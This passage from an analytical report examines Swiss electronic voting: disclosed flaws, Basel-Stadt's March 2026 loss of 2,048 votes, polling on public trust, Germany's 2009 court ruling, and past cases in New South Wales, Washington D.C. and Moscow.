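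A better estimate would need data on how often two people reported the same genuine flaw. Outsiders cannot make this estimate because Swiss Post's bounty updates do not count these duplicates separately. The updates give one total for rejected reports, covering those that Swiss Post could not reproduce and those that did not identify a vulnerability.

Research on e-voting more widely gives little reason for confidence. *Vestigial Vulnerabilities in Deployed Verifiable E-Voting Systems* (2025), by Haines and Jarrod Rose of the Australian National University, presents ten vulnerabilities or weaknesses in otherwise carefully designed and audited systems. It describes two categories of error that still seem common after experts have checked the core protocol and the basic cryptography.

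The number of known flaws also depends on what the rules define as a flaw. Haines observed that reviewers had confirmed fewer vulnerabilities in individual verifiability than in secrecy or the count. He suspected one reason was that the ordinance lets designers treat the canton's set-up computer as trustworthy for individual verifiability. An attack that starts from that computer therefore does not count as breaking the system.

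The number of flaws also changes over time. Each release adds new code, and the planned redesign will change the protocol itself, so a test that finds no flaws in one version is weaker evidence about the next. Haines expects the redesign to reduce the trust placed in the set-up computer and, if Swiss Post does it well, to prevent some of the flaws that have affected the count.

### The ballot box that Basel could not open

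On Friday 6 March 2026, two days before a federal vote, the Canton of Basel-Stadt announced that it could not read its electronic votes. About 10,300 registered voters abroad and 30 voters with disabilities had been able to vote online. Three PIN-protected USB sticks held the code for opening the electronic ballot box. In Swissinfo's *E-Voting-Debakel in Basel*, the cantonal spokesman Marco Greiner said that all three held the right code but none worked, although the staff had carried out the procedure successfully countless times.

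Several IT experts failed to solve the problem. The canton delayed publishing its result until 21 March, the last possible date, in case someone managed to recover the votes, but it never counted them. Swiss Post could not open the ballot box because the canton holds the last share of the key. This protects secrecy, but if that share is lost, nobody can read the votes.

The number of votes rose from about 1,800 on Friday to 2,048 on Saturday. Members of the Grosser Rat, Basel-Stadt's cantonal parliament, asked the government why it had not closed the online channel or displayed a warning as soon as it knew of the fault. They also asked whether anyone had told the 30 voters with disabilities, who lived in the canton and might still have voted on paper. When one voter abroad asked for another way to vote, the canton said it was too late, Swissinfo reported.

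The other electronic ballot boxes opened normally that weekend. The Federal Chancellery blamed irregularities in the handling of the PIN-protected sticks, did not rule out human error and saw no sign of a fault in Swiss Post's system, according to IT Magazine's *Bund bleibt trotz Panne in Basel-Stadt auf Kurs beim E-Voting* (2026). It said the results were too clear for the missing votes to change them, but the canton had violated the political rights of the people affected. Balthasar Glättli, a Green member of the National Council, said authorities would have had to repeat any of the four votes if its result had been extremely close.

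#### What the investigations have settled

The cantonal government suspended e-voting until the end of the year, ordered an external inquiry and put the funding of trials from 2027 on hold, according to Watson's *Nach Panne* (2026). It had planned to extend e-voting to 30 per cent of the electorate that summer. The public prosecutor found signs of a possible offence and opened a criminal case on suspicion of electoral fraud, the public broadcaster SRF reported. Opening the case does not establish that anyone tampered with the sticks.

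Two experts who had not examined the sticks offered explanations. Florian Moser, who had found the high-rated flaw of 2023, told SRF that the e-voting system had not been the problem and called it the best in the world. He pointed out that the International Association for Cryptologic Research had cancelled an internal election a few months earlier after losing a key. The security specialist Stefan Rothenbühler suspected a local error and said that people often forget that keys expire.

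A Swiss woman living in Alsace filed a complaint because the canton had not counted her vote. On 17 March the Basel government upheld it and acknowledged violating her political rights. She appealed to the Federal Supreme Court because she wanted the government to address her charge that the canton's chancellery had breached its duty of care. In November the court declared the appeal inadmissible. According to Inside IT, the court held that she had no legitimate interest in a further decision because the government had already granted her request.

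The ruling did not settle whether the chancellery had been careless. Inside IT's article of 30 November described the cause only as a technical fault and reported no result from the external inquiry or the criminal case.

#### Copies that fail together

Keeping three sticks gives much less protection if all three can fail for the same reason. If each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, independently of the others, all three would fail together about once in a million times. If the cause lay in how staff had prepared all of them, the chance of losing all three would be close to 1 per cent. Three examiners who share a blind spot present the same problem. The other cantons' decision to add different types of storage device reduces this risk, because a fault in one type is less likely to affect another.

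Hackers could not have found the weakness by attacking Swiss Post's servers, and the published code would not have shown it. The Chancellery's examiners could have found it, since their work covers the cantons' procedures. Adamiste completed its review of release 1.5 in the cantons on 9 January, two months before the vote, but the review covered only the effects of the new software. A rehearsal the day before the count, in which staff tried to open a test ballot box with the actual sticks, might have been more useful, provided they tested each stick under the same conditions as in the real count.

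### Instructions from an infected computer

The return codes protect people whose computers carry malware, but only if they know how to use the codes. *Know the Protocol!*, by Andreas Kuster, a Swiss computer scientist living abroad, described a weakness in this safeguard around the national elections of October 2023. Andrew Appel, a computer scientist at Princeton University who had written a five-part series on the Swiss system a year earlier, took up the finding. The security technologist Bruce Schneier then publicised it, according to Slashdot's *Why Switzerland's E-Voting System Is a Bad Idea*.

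The printed material did not explain the voting procedure, so voters learnt the steps from the website. On an infected computer, malware could show a fake page with different steps, for example one that skips the comparison of return codes and asks at once for the confirmation code. The malware could then send and confirm a different vote, which would look like any other vote to the servers.

A security researcher objected in Reversemode's *I'm a little bit surprised about today's Schneier blog post* (2023) that this was "not even a vulnerability but a malware-based social engineering attack". The objection is right in that the attack leaves the cryptography intact. But the ordinance does not list the voter's device among the parts that designers may assume are trustworthy for individual verifiability. The printed codes are meant to expose a compromised device, and they cannot do that reliably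 if the same device shows the voter the instructions for using them.

The website changes in release 1.5 should help people who start from the printed card and expect the screen to match it, but they help people who follow whatever the screen shows less.

Swiss Post also publishes hashes of the website's program files so that voters can check that the server has sent them the right ones. In 2023 it accepted Ben Smyth's suggestion that the instructions should also tell voters to make sure no other files load. Few people are likely to do this, and malware can falsify the result on an infected computer. It would be safer to print the full procedure on paper, where malware cannot change it, and to run trials to find out how many ordinary voters would notice a missing step.

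## Has open scrutiny made the Swiss trust e-voting?

Most Swiss people say they want e-voting, and most already said so in 2016, three years before Swiss Post published any code. It is much harder to tell whether the open code, bounties and intrusion tests have made people trust e-voting. Swiss pollsters have asked mainly about support, usage figures cover only people who chose to vote online, and researchers have run most of the relevant experiments in other countries.

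### Wanting it and trusting it

In April 2016 the LINK Institute interviewed 1,228 Swiss residents for the Centre for Democracy Aarau, a research institute. Milic, McArdle and Serdült (2016) reported in *Attitudes of Swiss Citizens Towards the Generalisation of E-Voting* that 69 per cent favoured introducing e-voting everywhere and 29 per cent opposed it. Two later polls found higher support, according to Swissinfo's *Three-quarters of Swiss in favour of e-voting option* and *Survey finds Swiss in favour of electronic voting*. Both came from organisations with an interest in e-voting, one for blind people, who need it to vote without help, and the other Swiss Post, which supplies it.

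| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Subject of the question | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | LINK for the Centre for Democracy Aarau | 1,228 residents | Introducing e-voting everywhere | 69% |
| May 2023 | gfs-zürich for the Swiss Federation of the Blind and Visually Impaired | 1,006 adults in German- and French-speaking Switzerland | E-voting as a complement to existing methods | 72% |
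| July 2025 | YouGov with Swiss Post | About 2,000 people aged 18 to 74 | E-voting in addition to the post and the ballot box | 78% |

These figures do not establish a rising trend. With samples of this size, the gap between 69 and 72 per cent could be due to chance. The later polls presented e-voting as an extra option, which is easier to agree to, and the 2023 poll left out Italian-speaking Switzerland, where trust in e-voting had been lowest in 2016. The polls suggest that the 2019 affair did not turn most people against e-voting permanently. But a large majority already favoured e-voting before the affair, so open scrutiny cannot have created that majority.

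Support for e-voting is also a poor measure of trust in it. In the 2016 survey, people rated from 0 to 10 how confident they were that each way of voting would register and count their vote. The average was 8.5 for the polling station, 8.2 for the post and 6.6 for the internet. Sixty-one per cent agreed that a vote is easier to manipulate over the internet than by post. Since 69 per cent wanted e-voting, at least 30 per cent must have held both views. Convenience probably explains much of this, because 82 per cent thought voting online was more comfortable than voting by post.

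Press reports of the later polls give no score to compare with that 6.6. In 2025, 43 per cent feared for the secrecy of the vote, while almost two-thirds trusted Swiss Post as the technical provider. In its annual report, under the title *Digital democracy*, Swiss Post left out the 43 per cent and presented trust in the company as trust in its system, writing that around two-thirds "explicitly trust Swiss Post's solution". Under the heading "Security creates trust", it added that the digital ballot box had withstood 8,800 attacks in the 2025 test, but it offered no evidence that the tests had produced the trust.

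### What people thought would reassure them

The 2016 interviewers also named seven measures and asked whether each would increase trust in e-voting.

| Measure | Would increase trust | Would not | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal code printed on the ballot to trace each vote | 68% | 22% | 11% |
| A test page for trying out e-voting | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| A security inspection by an outside expert | 55% | 33% | 12% |
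| A paper receipt sent by post | 43% | 47% | 9% |
| Opening the electronic ballot box in front of citizens | 38% | 38% | 24% |
| Publishing the source code | 22% | 21% | 57% |
| Being able to change an electronic vote until election day | 22% | 68% | 10% |

More than half of respondents had no opinion on publishing the source code, the measure that exposed flaws in sVote 2.1 three years later. Milic and colleagues presumed that people did not know what source code was, and highly educated respondents had as much difficulty answering as others. The researchers were surprised that inspection by an expert reassured more people than inspection by ordinary citizens. The order of the measures was the same among respondents who distrusted e-voting, but each measure convinced fewer of them.

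The respondents' answers suggest that if publishing the source code raises trust at all, it does so indirectly, by letting experts inspect the system and vouch for it. But people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds, and nobody had shown these respondents an inspection report, let alone one that found problems. Opponents regard the reliance on experts as the weak point. In the consultation on the new rules, the Swiss Pirate Party (Piratenpartei, 2021) objected that only a tiny fraction of the electorate understands such systems.

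Poll support for a proposal can also shrink during a campaign. Seven weeks before the national vote of September 2025 on a state electronic identity, 20 Minuten and Tamedia (2025) polled 21,279 people through their news sites, and 56 per cent backed the law. It passed with 50.4 per cent. The polling institute gfs.bern (2025) concluded afterwards that the result mainly reflected people's political outlook and their trust in institutions. E-voting has not yet faced a national campaign of that kind.

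Public attitudes to digitalisation may not help e-voting. *Digitalisierung unter Druck* (2026), a gfs.bern survey for the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, found that most respondents were critical of how digitalisation affects democracy. They accepted digital services that supplement offline ones and exclude nobody, which describes e-voting as the cantons now offer it. The survey is dated a month before Basel-Stadt lost its electronic votes in March 2026, and no representative poll on e-voting seems to have appeared since the loss. There also seem to be no results yet from the voter surveys that the Federal Chancellery planned for the second half of the year.

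### Who votes online

On 29 November 2026 Neuchâtel offered e-voting for the first time since 2019. Of its electorate, 16.5 per cent had registered, and about half of those voters used it, casting roughly a fifth of all votes in the canton. In Graubünden 18.4 per cent of votes were cast electronically, Inside IT reported. In St Gallen 66 of the 75 communes take part, but only about 5 per cent of the canton's eligible voters cast an electronic vote.

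Neuchâtel's chancellery pointed out that 51 per cent of voters registered for e-voting had voted online, while turnout in the whole canton was 42 per cent. People who never vote have little reason to register, so the registered group would probably have voted more than average anyway. The difference therefore does not show that e-voting raised turnout or that voters have come to trust it.

Registration also filters out the people whose trust is most in doubt. People who think the system is rigged stay with paper, but so do people who find postal voting easy enough. In 2016, 44 per cent said postal voting was so simple that e-voting was unnecessary. The figures on use cannot show how many people avoid e-voting for each reason. Both groups still have to accept a result that includes other people's electronic votes, so public legitimacy depends on them as much as on the users.

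Even among users, it is hard to separate cause from effect. The 30 people in the 2016 survey who had voted online gave e-voting a trust score of 8.0, the same as they gave postal voting. Milic and colleagues suggested that experience builds trust. That is plausible, but perhaps only people who already trusted e-voting had tried it, and 30 people are too few to show which explanation is right.

Voters abroad have a more practical reason to vote online, since for many of them a postal ballot may arrive too late. On average, 60 per cent of those who took part in a ballot voted online, according to Swiss Post's *A year of e-voting* (2024), but many may have done so despite their doubts. Their registration for e-voting is no sign of trust either, because Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau register their voters abroad automatically, according to the Federal Chancellery's risk assessment, *Risikobeurteilung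 Vote électronique* (2026).

That document also records that the number of voters living in Switzerland who received e-voting material grew from 1,248 in June 2023 to 32,158 in March 2026, not counting Basel-Stadt. When only four cantons had resumed trials, a Swissinfo survey of all 26 found six more that were planning or discussing e-voting. Two of those, Lucerne and Neuchâtel, have since started. Geneva was due to launch in 2026 but did not offer e-voting in November. The growth shows that officials in a few cantons have confidence in the system and that some of their residents want it.

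The failure of a popular initiative against e-voting is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. In March 2019, days after the flaw in the shuffle proof became public, a committee of politicians and computer experts prepared to collect signatures for a five-year moratorium. Swissinfo reported that it needed 100,000 within 18 months to force a national vote. The committee did not succeed, but by the end of July 2019 every canton had stopped offering e-voting, so there was little left to stop, and the last months of the collection period fell during the pandemic.

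### What experiments have found

The study closest to the Swiss question is *Investigating transparency dimensions for internet voting* (Agbesi, Budurushi and colleagues, 2024), which identified five dimensions of transparency from earlier research and surveyed 500 people about them. Respondents considered it necessary that voters get information about the system's security, that independent experts test it before the election, and that someone monitors the election and verifies its integrity. They also wanted a remedy for security breaches and consequences for those responsible. The study did not vary transparency and compare the results, so it cannot show whether meeting these expectations would increase trust.

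For *Support for digitising the ballot box*, Turnbull-Dugarte and Devine showed each of 1,200 people in Britain five pairs of invented proposals for internet voting in May 2022. Each proposal combined randomly chosen features, such as its cost, effect on fraud and the bodies that endorsed it. Participants picked the proposal they preferred from each pair and rated how trustworthy each one was compared with voting in person. If a feature made no difference, participants would choose a proposal that included it about half the time.

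Participants chose proposals that reduced the risk of fraud 61 per cent of the time, those that left it unchanged 52 per cent of the time, and those that increased it 36 per cent of the time. Increasing the risk therefore had a larger effect (16 points) than reducing it (9 points). Participants chose proposals endorsed by the United Nations, the European Union, Britain's Electoral Commission or the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, at least 50 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for proposals without an endorsement. Trust was harder to shift, as participants rated internet voting about 10 points less trustworthy than voting in person whatever its design, and a higher risk of fraud lowered the rating further.

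The experiment did not vary open code, audits or verifiability, but it points to a problem for any public testing scheme. Finding and fixing a serious flaw makes a system safer, yet it looks like a sign of higher risk to someone who reads only the headline. If bad news counts for almost twice as much as good news, a testing programme that works well could lower trust for years.

Who runs the system can matter too. *Are British voters ready for i-voting?*, published in The Loop, describes a British survey experiment by Fisher and Savani. People given no extra information rated their willingness to vote online at 6.5 out of 10 on average. The average was 6.9 among those who read that a public body would run the system, but reading that a technology firm would run it did not raise willingness significantly. Swiss Post is state-owned, so some of the trust in its system may come from that rather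 than from the tests.

Researchers disagree about whether trust in institutions or trust in technology does more to make people choose internet voting. In *Trust in government or in technology?*, Abdala, Plescia and colleagues report a preregistered online experiment in Estonia, where internet voting is widespread. They found that trust in the technology mattered more, but the two kinds of trust were strongly correlated, which makes them hard to separate. Kozminski University's *What drives internet voting* presents research that found trust in institutions mattered most. This disagreement is important for Switzerland because expert reviews provide evidence about the technology. If institutions matter more, how a cantonal chancellery handles three USB sticks could affect trust more than mathematical proofs do.

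#### When safeguards and attacks make people uneasy

Giving voters a way to check their vote can lower their trust. *User Experience Design for E-Voting* (2021) asked people about an app that let them verify their vote, and found that the verification step mostly had this effect. One participant said, "If I trust the application I don't see why we should verify". Others felt safer because of the step. These comments come from a small study, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is.

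*Intelligo ut Confido* (2024), which describes an experiment on understanding and trust in verifiable voting, draws on an explanation by the researcher Wolter Pieters. In his account, people have confidence in a familiar system that works, without thinking much about it. When a new system comes with safeguards and a comparison with the old one, they have to decide whether to trust it, and some decide not to. This would help explain why confidence in Swiss postal voting survived the fraud in Vernier, while e-voting, which has far more checks, still has to be justified to the public.

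News of attacks may damage trust even when the attacks fail. Researchers who surveyed more than 3,000 American voters around the 2024 presidential election argue that sensational headlines about a single failed intrusion are enough to shake public trust, according to Georgia Tech. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Cyber attacks erode confidence in voting tech* (2025) reports that, in research of this kind, supporters of the losing candidate lost the most trust. Attacks on power grids and other utilities also made people doubt the vote, although they had nothing to do with the election, and those who had voted on digital machines were the most shaken.

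American voters are more divided than Swiss ones, and those attacks were hostile, whereas Swiss Post invites its attackers. Readers who understand the difference may well find a failed attack reassuring, but those who see only "8,800 attacks" may not.

### "Hacked", "unaffected" and "passed"

Few citizens read an examiner's report, so what they know of the tests comes from headlines, press releases and politicians. In March 2019 there were headlines about hackers while Swiss Post announced "Ballot box not hacked", and opponents of e-voting said that the flaw had permanently undermined trust in online voting. In July 2026 Swiss Post described its latest test as "passed", although the testers had found a high-severity fault.

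The Basel failure drew a much stronger political reaction than any test result since the restart. The authorities distinguished the canton's mistake from Swiss Post's product, and the Chancellery said the e-voting system was unaffected, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The Chancellery later told SRF that the incident underlined the need for trials.

The political scientist Lucas Leemann called the failure a significant setback because it "gives opponents a concrete example to point to", Swissinfo reported in *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted* (2026). Michael Hermann, a political scientist who runs the research institute Sotomo, called it devastating and thought it would set e-voting back years. He also rejected the authorities' distinction between human error and a fault in the system, arguing that "any human error is also related to the system",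 which should be secure enough to rule such errors out.

Hermann has the better argument about trust. The Chancellery needs to know which part failed so that it can decide whether other cantons may continue e-voting, but for the people who cast the 2,048 uncounted votes, the system includes the canton's staff and their USB sticks. Hermann's forecast of a delay has so far proved right mainly in Basel-Stadt, which put its expansion on hold. Lucerne and Neuchâtel started trials within nine months. Without a new poll, nobody can say whether public trust fell.

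Some politicians spoke as if the failure had damaged trust. Franz Grüter of the right-wing Swiss People's Party, a long-standing opponent, wanted the Chancellery to abandon the project because even minor mishaps would damage trust in democracy. Balthasar Glättli of the Greens said that everything had to run smoothly for people to accept a result. Supporters of both parties had also been among the most sceptical in 2016, although the sample included few Greens. The failure may therefore have strengthened existing doubts more than it created new ones.

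People in Basel directed much of their anger at the canton. One member of its parliament, whose sister was affected, wrote in a formal question to the government (*Interpellation Nr. 28*, 2026) that the failure had damaged citizens' trust in the worst way. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician who lives in Alsace, stood outside the city hall with a sign reading "My vote doesn't count". She blamed the canton for informing voters too late, but still called e-voting an important connection for people abroad.

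The Chancellery updated its risk assessment after Basel and wrote that the situation had not changed significantly since January. It rated a lack of public acceptance as unlikely, though deserving special attention, and considered a media campaign against e-voting more likely. Its list of possible triggers for such a campaign includes events abroad, false claims about verifiability and poor communication by the authorities, but not a failure in Switzerland.

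### An experiment that could answer the question

No study so far seems to isolate the effect of the Swiss tests on trust. The tests apply to one national system, so researchers have no canton with e-voting but without the tests for comparison. Pollsters could survey people before and after each summer's intrusion test, but other news in the same weeks would affect the answers, and many respondents would not have heard of the test.

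Researchers could instead vary what people hear. They could divide a representative sample of Swiss voters at random into four groups and give each a short, accurate text:

- **Group A** reads only how e-voting works.
- **Group B** also reads that the code is public and that outsiders can earn money by reporting flaws.
- **Group C** reads the same as group B, plus the fact that nobody has broken into the system in a public test.
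- **Group D** reads the same as group B, plus the Chancellery's figures up to 30 March 2026: 1,108 reports, six of them of high severity, and €244,900 in rewards.

Comparing A with B would show whether openness itself raises trust, and comparing C with D would show how much trust depends on which true facts people hear. A further group could read the same facts as D, plus an independent expert's statement that Swiss Post had repaired the flaws. All groups would answer the trust question from 2016, so that researchers could compare their scores with the earlier 6.6. Researchers should also ask whether participants would accept a narrow defeat decided by electronic ballots, because losers' acceptance is a harder test of legitimacy than the trust question.

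The sample need not be huge. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

people, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. If σ is 2.5 points on the scale from 0 to 10, and δ is 0.4, the size of the effect that Fisher and Savani found, n is about 613. Four groups would need some 2,450 people, not many more than YouGov and Swiss Post surveyed in 2025.

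The experiment would measure a first reaction to a text, which might fade or change once people heard opponents' arguments. To study longer-term effects, researchers could survey residents of the communes where Graubünden and Lucerne are due to introduce e-voting, and of similar communes without it, before and after it arrives. Comparing the two groups would show whether living with e-voting builds trust, but not whether the tests do, because both groups would have heard the same news about the tests.

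## When can experts' checking stand in for citizens' own?

Most Swiss voters cannot judge code or a shuffle proof, so e-voting works only if they can reasonably rely on people who can. In 2009 Germany's highest court rejected that kind of reliance in German elections.

### The German ruling

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stood in polling stations and stored the votes only electronically. Two people challenged the election. The interior ministry had refused to release the test reports on the machines, citing Nedap's company secrets.

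Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) that elections must be public, a principle it based on the constitution's commitments to democracy, the republic and the rule of law. The court reasoned that parliament gets its authority from the vote, so voters must be able to satisfy themselves that the vote was lawful, and officials' duty to run elections properly is not enough. Because elections in a republic concern all citizens, monitoring them is also a task for citizens, and each must be able to check the essential steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

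The court applied this strictly to computers because one programming error can affect every vote on a machine, or on every machine that runs the program. Rigging paper ballots, by contrast, takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. Voters must therefore be able to verify that the machine has recorded their vote accurately, at least as a basis for a recount. A message on a screen is not enough, and neither is a printed total, which shows only that the machine processed as many votes as there were voters.

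The court also considered the approach that Switzerland later adopted. It held that involving the public in testing, or publishing test reports and source code, does little to give citizens the control they need, because only specialists can evaluate such material and the tests take place long before the vote.

By the court's reasoning, even a flawless voting machine would have been unconstitutional if citizens could not check it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, told the court that it had examined a closely related Nedap model with Dutch activists, and that a person with brief training could swap a storage chip in less than five minutes. But the court left open whether the machines met the technical rules.

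#### How far it reaches

The judges gave examples of acceptable voting computers, such as a machine that prints each vote on paper for the voter to check and keeps the paper for a recount, and they left room for other technical solutions. The Chaos Computer Club called the result a de facto ban, because the requirements destroy the economic case for the machines. Germany's Federal Returning Officer, who oversees national elections, describes the judgment more neutrally as setting rules for their use.

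The court allowed exceptions where another constitutional interest justifies them. Postal voting qualifies because it lets more people take part. Faster results and fewer spoiled ballots did not justify using machines that citizens could not check themselves. Supporters of internet voting for citizens abroad could cite the postal exception, since many of those citizens cannot return a paper ballot in time. The judgment does not settle whether that argument would succeed. The judges also let the 2005 result stand because they saw no sign that any machine had malfunctioned and gave more weight to keeping an elected parliament in place.

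Swiss e-voting would meet part of the German standard. Voters can compare return codes without any expertise, although they have to trust the printing office. The servers produce their proofs during the count, so the complaint that expert tests come too early does not apply to those proofs. But ordinary citizens cannot check a shuffle proof, so the count would not meet the standard.

### Evidence that convinces the losers

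The computer scientists Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues argue in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) that an election must both produce the right outcome and convince everyone of it, especially the losers. Because losers have good reason to doubt the result and the people who run the election may be dishonest, officials' assurances carry little weight, and any observer should be able to verify the result from evidence. The researchers held at the time that no purely electronic system could provide such evidence without endangering the secrecy of the vote.

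Their standard allows more reliance on experts than the German court's. Voters who have to rely on other people or on software to check a result should be free to choose which ones. A losing party that understands no cryptography could then hire a cryptographer it trusts.

Switzerland only partly meets this condition. Anyone can choose whose review of the published code to believe, but without a public record of the encrypted votes and proofs, a losing party may have to rely on the canton's own auditors.

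### The case for relying on experts

The Swiss Federal Chancellery relies on auditors and outside critics to check e-voting on citizens' behalf, under rules that Haines, Pereira and Teague have praised. The idea is that citizens don't need to understand a proof as long as they know that rival experts, who would gain by exposing a fault, have looked for one and may publish whatever they find.

Sam Campbell, who ran Scytl's Australian business, acknowledged to a parliamentary inquiry in New South Wales that online voting is hard to understand without advanced knowledge (Campbell, 2020, *Scytl response to questions on notice*). He said Scytl therefore aimed to build a product that withstands scrutiny by others, who can then serve as a "proxy" for the public's need for confidence. He also compared online voting with postal voting, where a postal worker could read or change a ballot with little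 risk that the voter would find out. Neither argument depends on Campbell's commercial interest in the product.

#### When silence is informative

The argument from rival experts can be put in numbers. Let *f* be the probability that experts find a serious flaw if one exists, and *p* the probability that they then publish it. If there is a flaw, the public hears nothing with probability

1 − f × p

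Suppose experts have a 0.8 chance of finding a flaw if there is one (f), and a citizen initially thinks a flaw as likely as not. If experts always publish what they find and raise no false alarms, the probability of hearing nothing is 0.2 if there is a flaw and 1 if there is none. Hearing nothing should then lower the citizen's estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50 per cent to 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17 per cent. If a secrecy agreement cuts the chance of publication (p) to 0.1, the probability of hearing nothing when there is a flaw rises to 0.92, and the estimate falls only to 48 per cent, even though equally skilled experts have done the same work.

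#### Is postal voting a fair comparison?

The comparison with postal voting is a strong reply to anyone who demands a perfectly checkable system, especially in Switzerland, where most people vote by post. It is a weaker defence of e-voting, because postal fraud usually has to be done one envelope at a time, while one dishonest server could have altered many votes in the 2019 system. Paper ballots can also be recounted. Campbell himself observed that ordinary people generally understand the risks of postal voting. They can therefore accept those risks knowingly, whereas with e-voting they learn that experts have accepted the risks for them.

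The German ideal also has a weakness, because although any citizen may watch a paper count, few do, and most already rely on the neighbours and party workers who attend. But almost any adult could learn to take a watcher's place in an evening, whereas very few people can find a flaw in a shuffle proof.

### Five conditions

Relying on experts is reasonable, then, if they are likely to find and expose a serious fault and if exposure has consequences. That requires at least five things:

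1. **A legal right to read, test and publish.** If the owner can keep findings secret, silence tells citizens very little.
2. **Checkers who choose themselves.** Reviewers whom an authority hires see what it asks them to see. Opponents of a system have the strongest motive to find faults, and losers are more likely to believe them.
3. **A stated property whose failure someone can demonstrate.** Nobody can refute a claim that a system is "secure". Lewis, Pereira and Teague could refute the claim that only an honest shuffle passes the checks, because they could produce a dishonest one that passed.
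4. **An authority obliged to act.** Bernhard and colleagues point out that a failed check protects nobody unless it reaches authorities who respond appropriately.
5. **A public record of findings and responses.** This lets people who cannot follow a warning see whether anyone answered it.

Switzerland has come close to meeting all five conditions since 2022, although Swiss Post still rates the severity of flaws in its own system and the authorities may tolerate small risks. Four foreign cases met fewer.

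| Condition | New South Wales, 2019 | Washington, D.C., 2010 | Moscow, 2019 | Australian Capital Territory, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to read, test and publish | Not before the election | Open code and test, unclear legal protection | Open code and test, no specification | Open code, but incomplete |
| Self-chosen checkers | Only through the Swiss code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demonstrable property | Yes, but outsiders could not test it | For break-ins, not for the count | For encryption, not for the count | For secrecy, not for the count |
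| Authority that acts | Commission judged its own system | Board cancelled online return | City repaired the encryption | Commission installed repairs |
| Public record | Press statements | Officials first cited "usability issues" | City cut access to the votes | Researchers' reports |

### New South Wales: the same flaw, a different response

The Australian state of New South Wales also bought its online voting system, iVote, from Scytl. During the 2015 state election, Halderman and Teague examined the live system without an invitation. *The New South Wales iVote System* (Halderman and Teague, 2015) showed that an attacker on the network could insert code into voters' browsers and change their votes. The state's security reviews had missed this, and 66,000 people had voted by the time officials fixed it. The last seat in the upper house was decided by 3,177 votes. According to the NSW Electoral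 Commission's *Report on security of the iVote system*, a parliamentary committee wanted the state to use iVote in 2019 only if it had dealt with the committee's security concerns.

In January 2019 the NSW Electoral Commission invited researchers to read the iVote source code. Teague said they would have had to agree not to disclose their findings for up to five years, according to CIO's *NSW Electoral Commission invites scrutiny of iVote source code*.

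Voting through iVote opened in New South Wales on 11 March 2019. The next day, Teague and her colleagues published the flaw in the Swiss system's shuffle. The state's electoral commission confirmed that iVote had the same flaw but declared the system safe to use, according to iTnews' *NSW Electoral Commission confirms iVote contains critical Scytl crypto defect*. The commission said the shuffling computer was not connected to any other, so an attacker would need physical access, the right credentials and the right code. This defence ignored insiders, as had a similar one from Swiss Post. Scytl delivered a patch on 15 March, eight days before election day and before the shuffle began.

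The commission was also confident that the second Swiss flaw, in the decryption proofs, was not relevant to iVote, according to iTnews' *Second flaw found in Swiss e-voting system*. Few outsiders could contradict it, because Scytl published key parts of the code only on 30 July, four months after the election. Teague then showed that a slightly modified attack worked, according to the University of Melbourne's *Report exposes flaw in iVote system used in NSW election*. A corrupt process could have turned valid votes into invalid ones and still produced a proof that passed verification. Campbell maintained that nobody could have exploited this undetected or on a large scale. The commission reported no sign of interference and began installing a better proof, according to Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW's iVote platform confirmed by researcher*. Of the 74 people who applied to read the code, only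 Teague reported a flaw.

New South Wales learnt about the shuffle flaw because Swiss law had required Scytl's code to be made public. The Swiss Federal Chancellery compared the system with a written legal standard and announced that it fell short, while the commission in New South Wales considered whether an attack was likely and kept iVote running. The Swiss had a somewhat easier decision, because they had not yet used their version in a real vote, whereas stopping iVote would have disrupted an election already under way.

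iVote collected 234,404 votes, 4.9 per cent of the total and about half the number the commission had expected, according to iTnews' *iVote uptake falls short in NSW election*. The shortfall could reflect distrust after the news of the flaw, or merely a poor forecast. In the end, cryptography did not bring iVote down. The system became overloaded during the local elections of December 2021, and a judge ordered three councils to vote again, according to ITPro's *Supreme Court rules NSW elections void after IT glitch*. The commission shelved iVote in 2022. It plans to bring back online voting in 2027 only for people with low vision, according to iTnews' *NSW takes first steps at restarting internet voting strategy*. As in Basel, people who could not get their votes counted had more effect than a forged proof.

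### Washington, D.C.: a break-in anyone could hear

In 2010 the District of Columbia planned to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. It published the code and invited anyone to attack a mock election. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how a University of Michigan team gained almost complete control of the server within 48 hours. One line of code had double quotation marks where it needed single ones, which let the team hide commands in the name of a ballot file. They replaced every vote and worked out how nearly everyone had voted. They also found the letters containing real voters' login details for the coming election.

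The team made the final "thank you" page play their university's fight song so that the break-in would be obvious to people without technical knowledge. Officials responded about 36 hours later, after someone on a mailing list asked what the tune was. They stopped the test, citing "usability issues", and dropped the online return of ballots.

The song partly answers the German court's objection. It took experts to find the flaw, but anyone who heard the music could tell that an outsider controlled the website. A demonstration like this can make an expert finding clear to the public, which a report on generators and exponents cannot do.

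The outcome also depended on luck, because the system would probably have passed if the Michigan team had stayed away. The server's logs showed only a handful of simple attacks by other testers. The board had announced the start date three days in advance and left testers' legal protection unclear. Real voters were to start using the system three days after the test was due to end. In *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System*, Schneier worried most about a clean result, because people would think it meant something.

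### Moscow: a repaired cipher and an uncheckable count

Moscow tried online voting in three of its 45 districts in its September 2019 city election. That July, it posted some of the code and offered up to two million roubles, about $30,000, to people who could break the system. One challenge was to decrypt sample votes within 12 hours, the length of election day.

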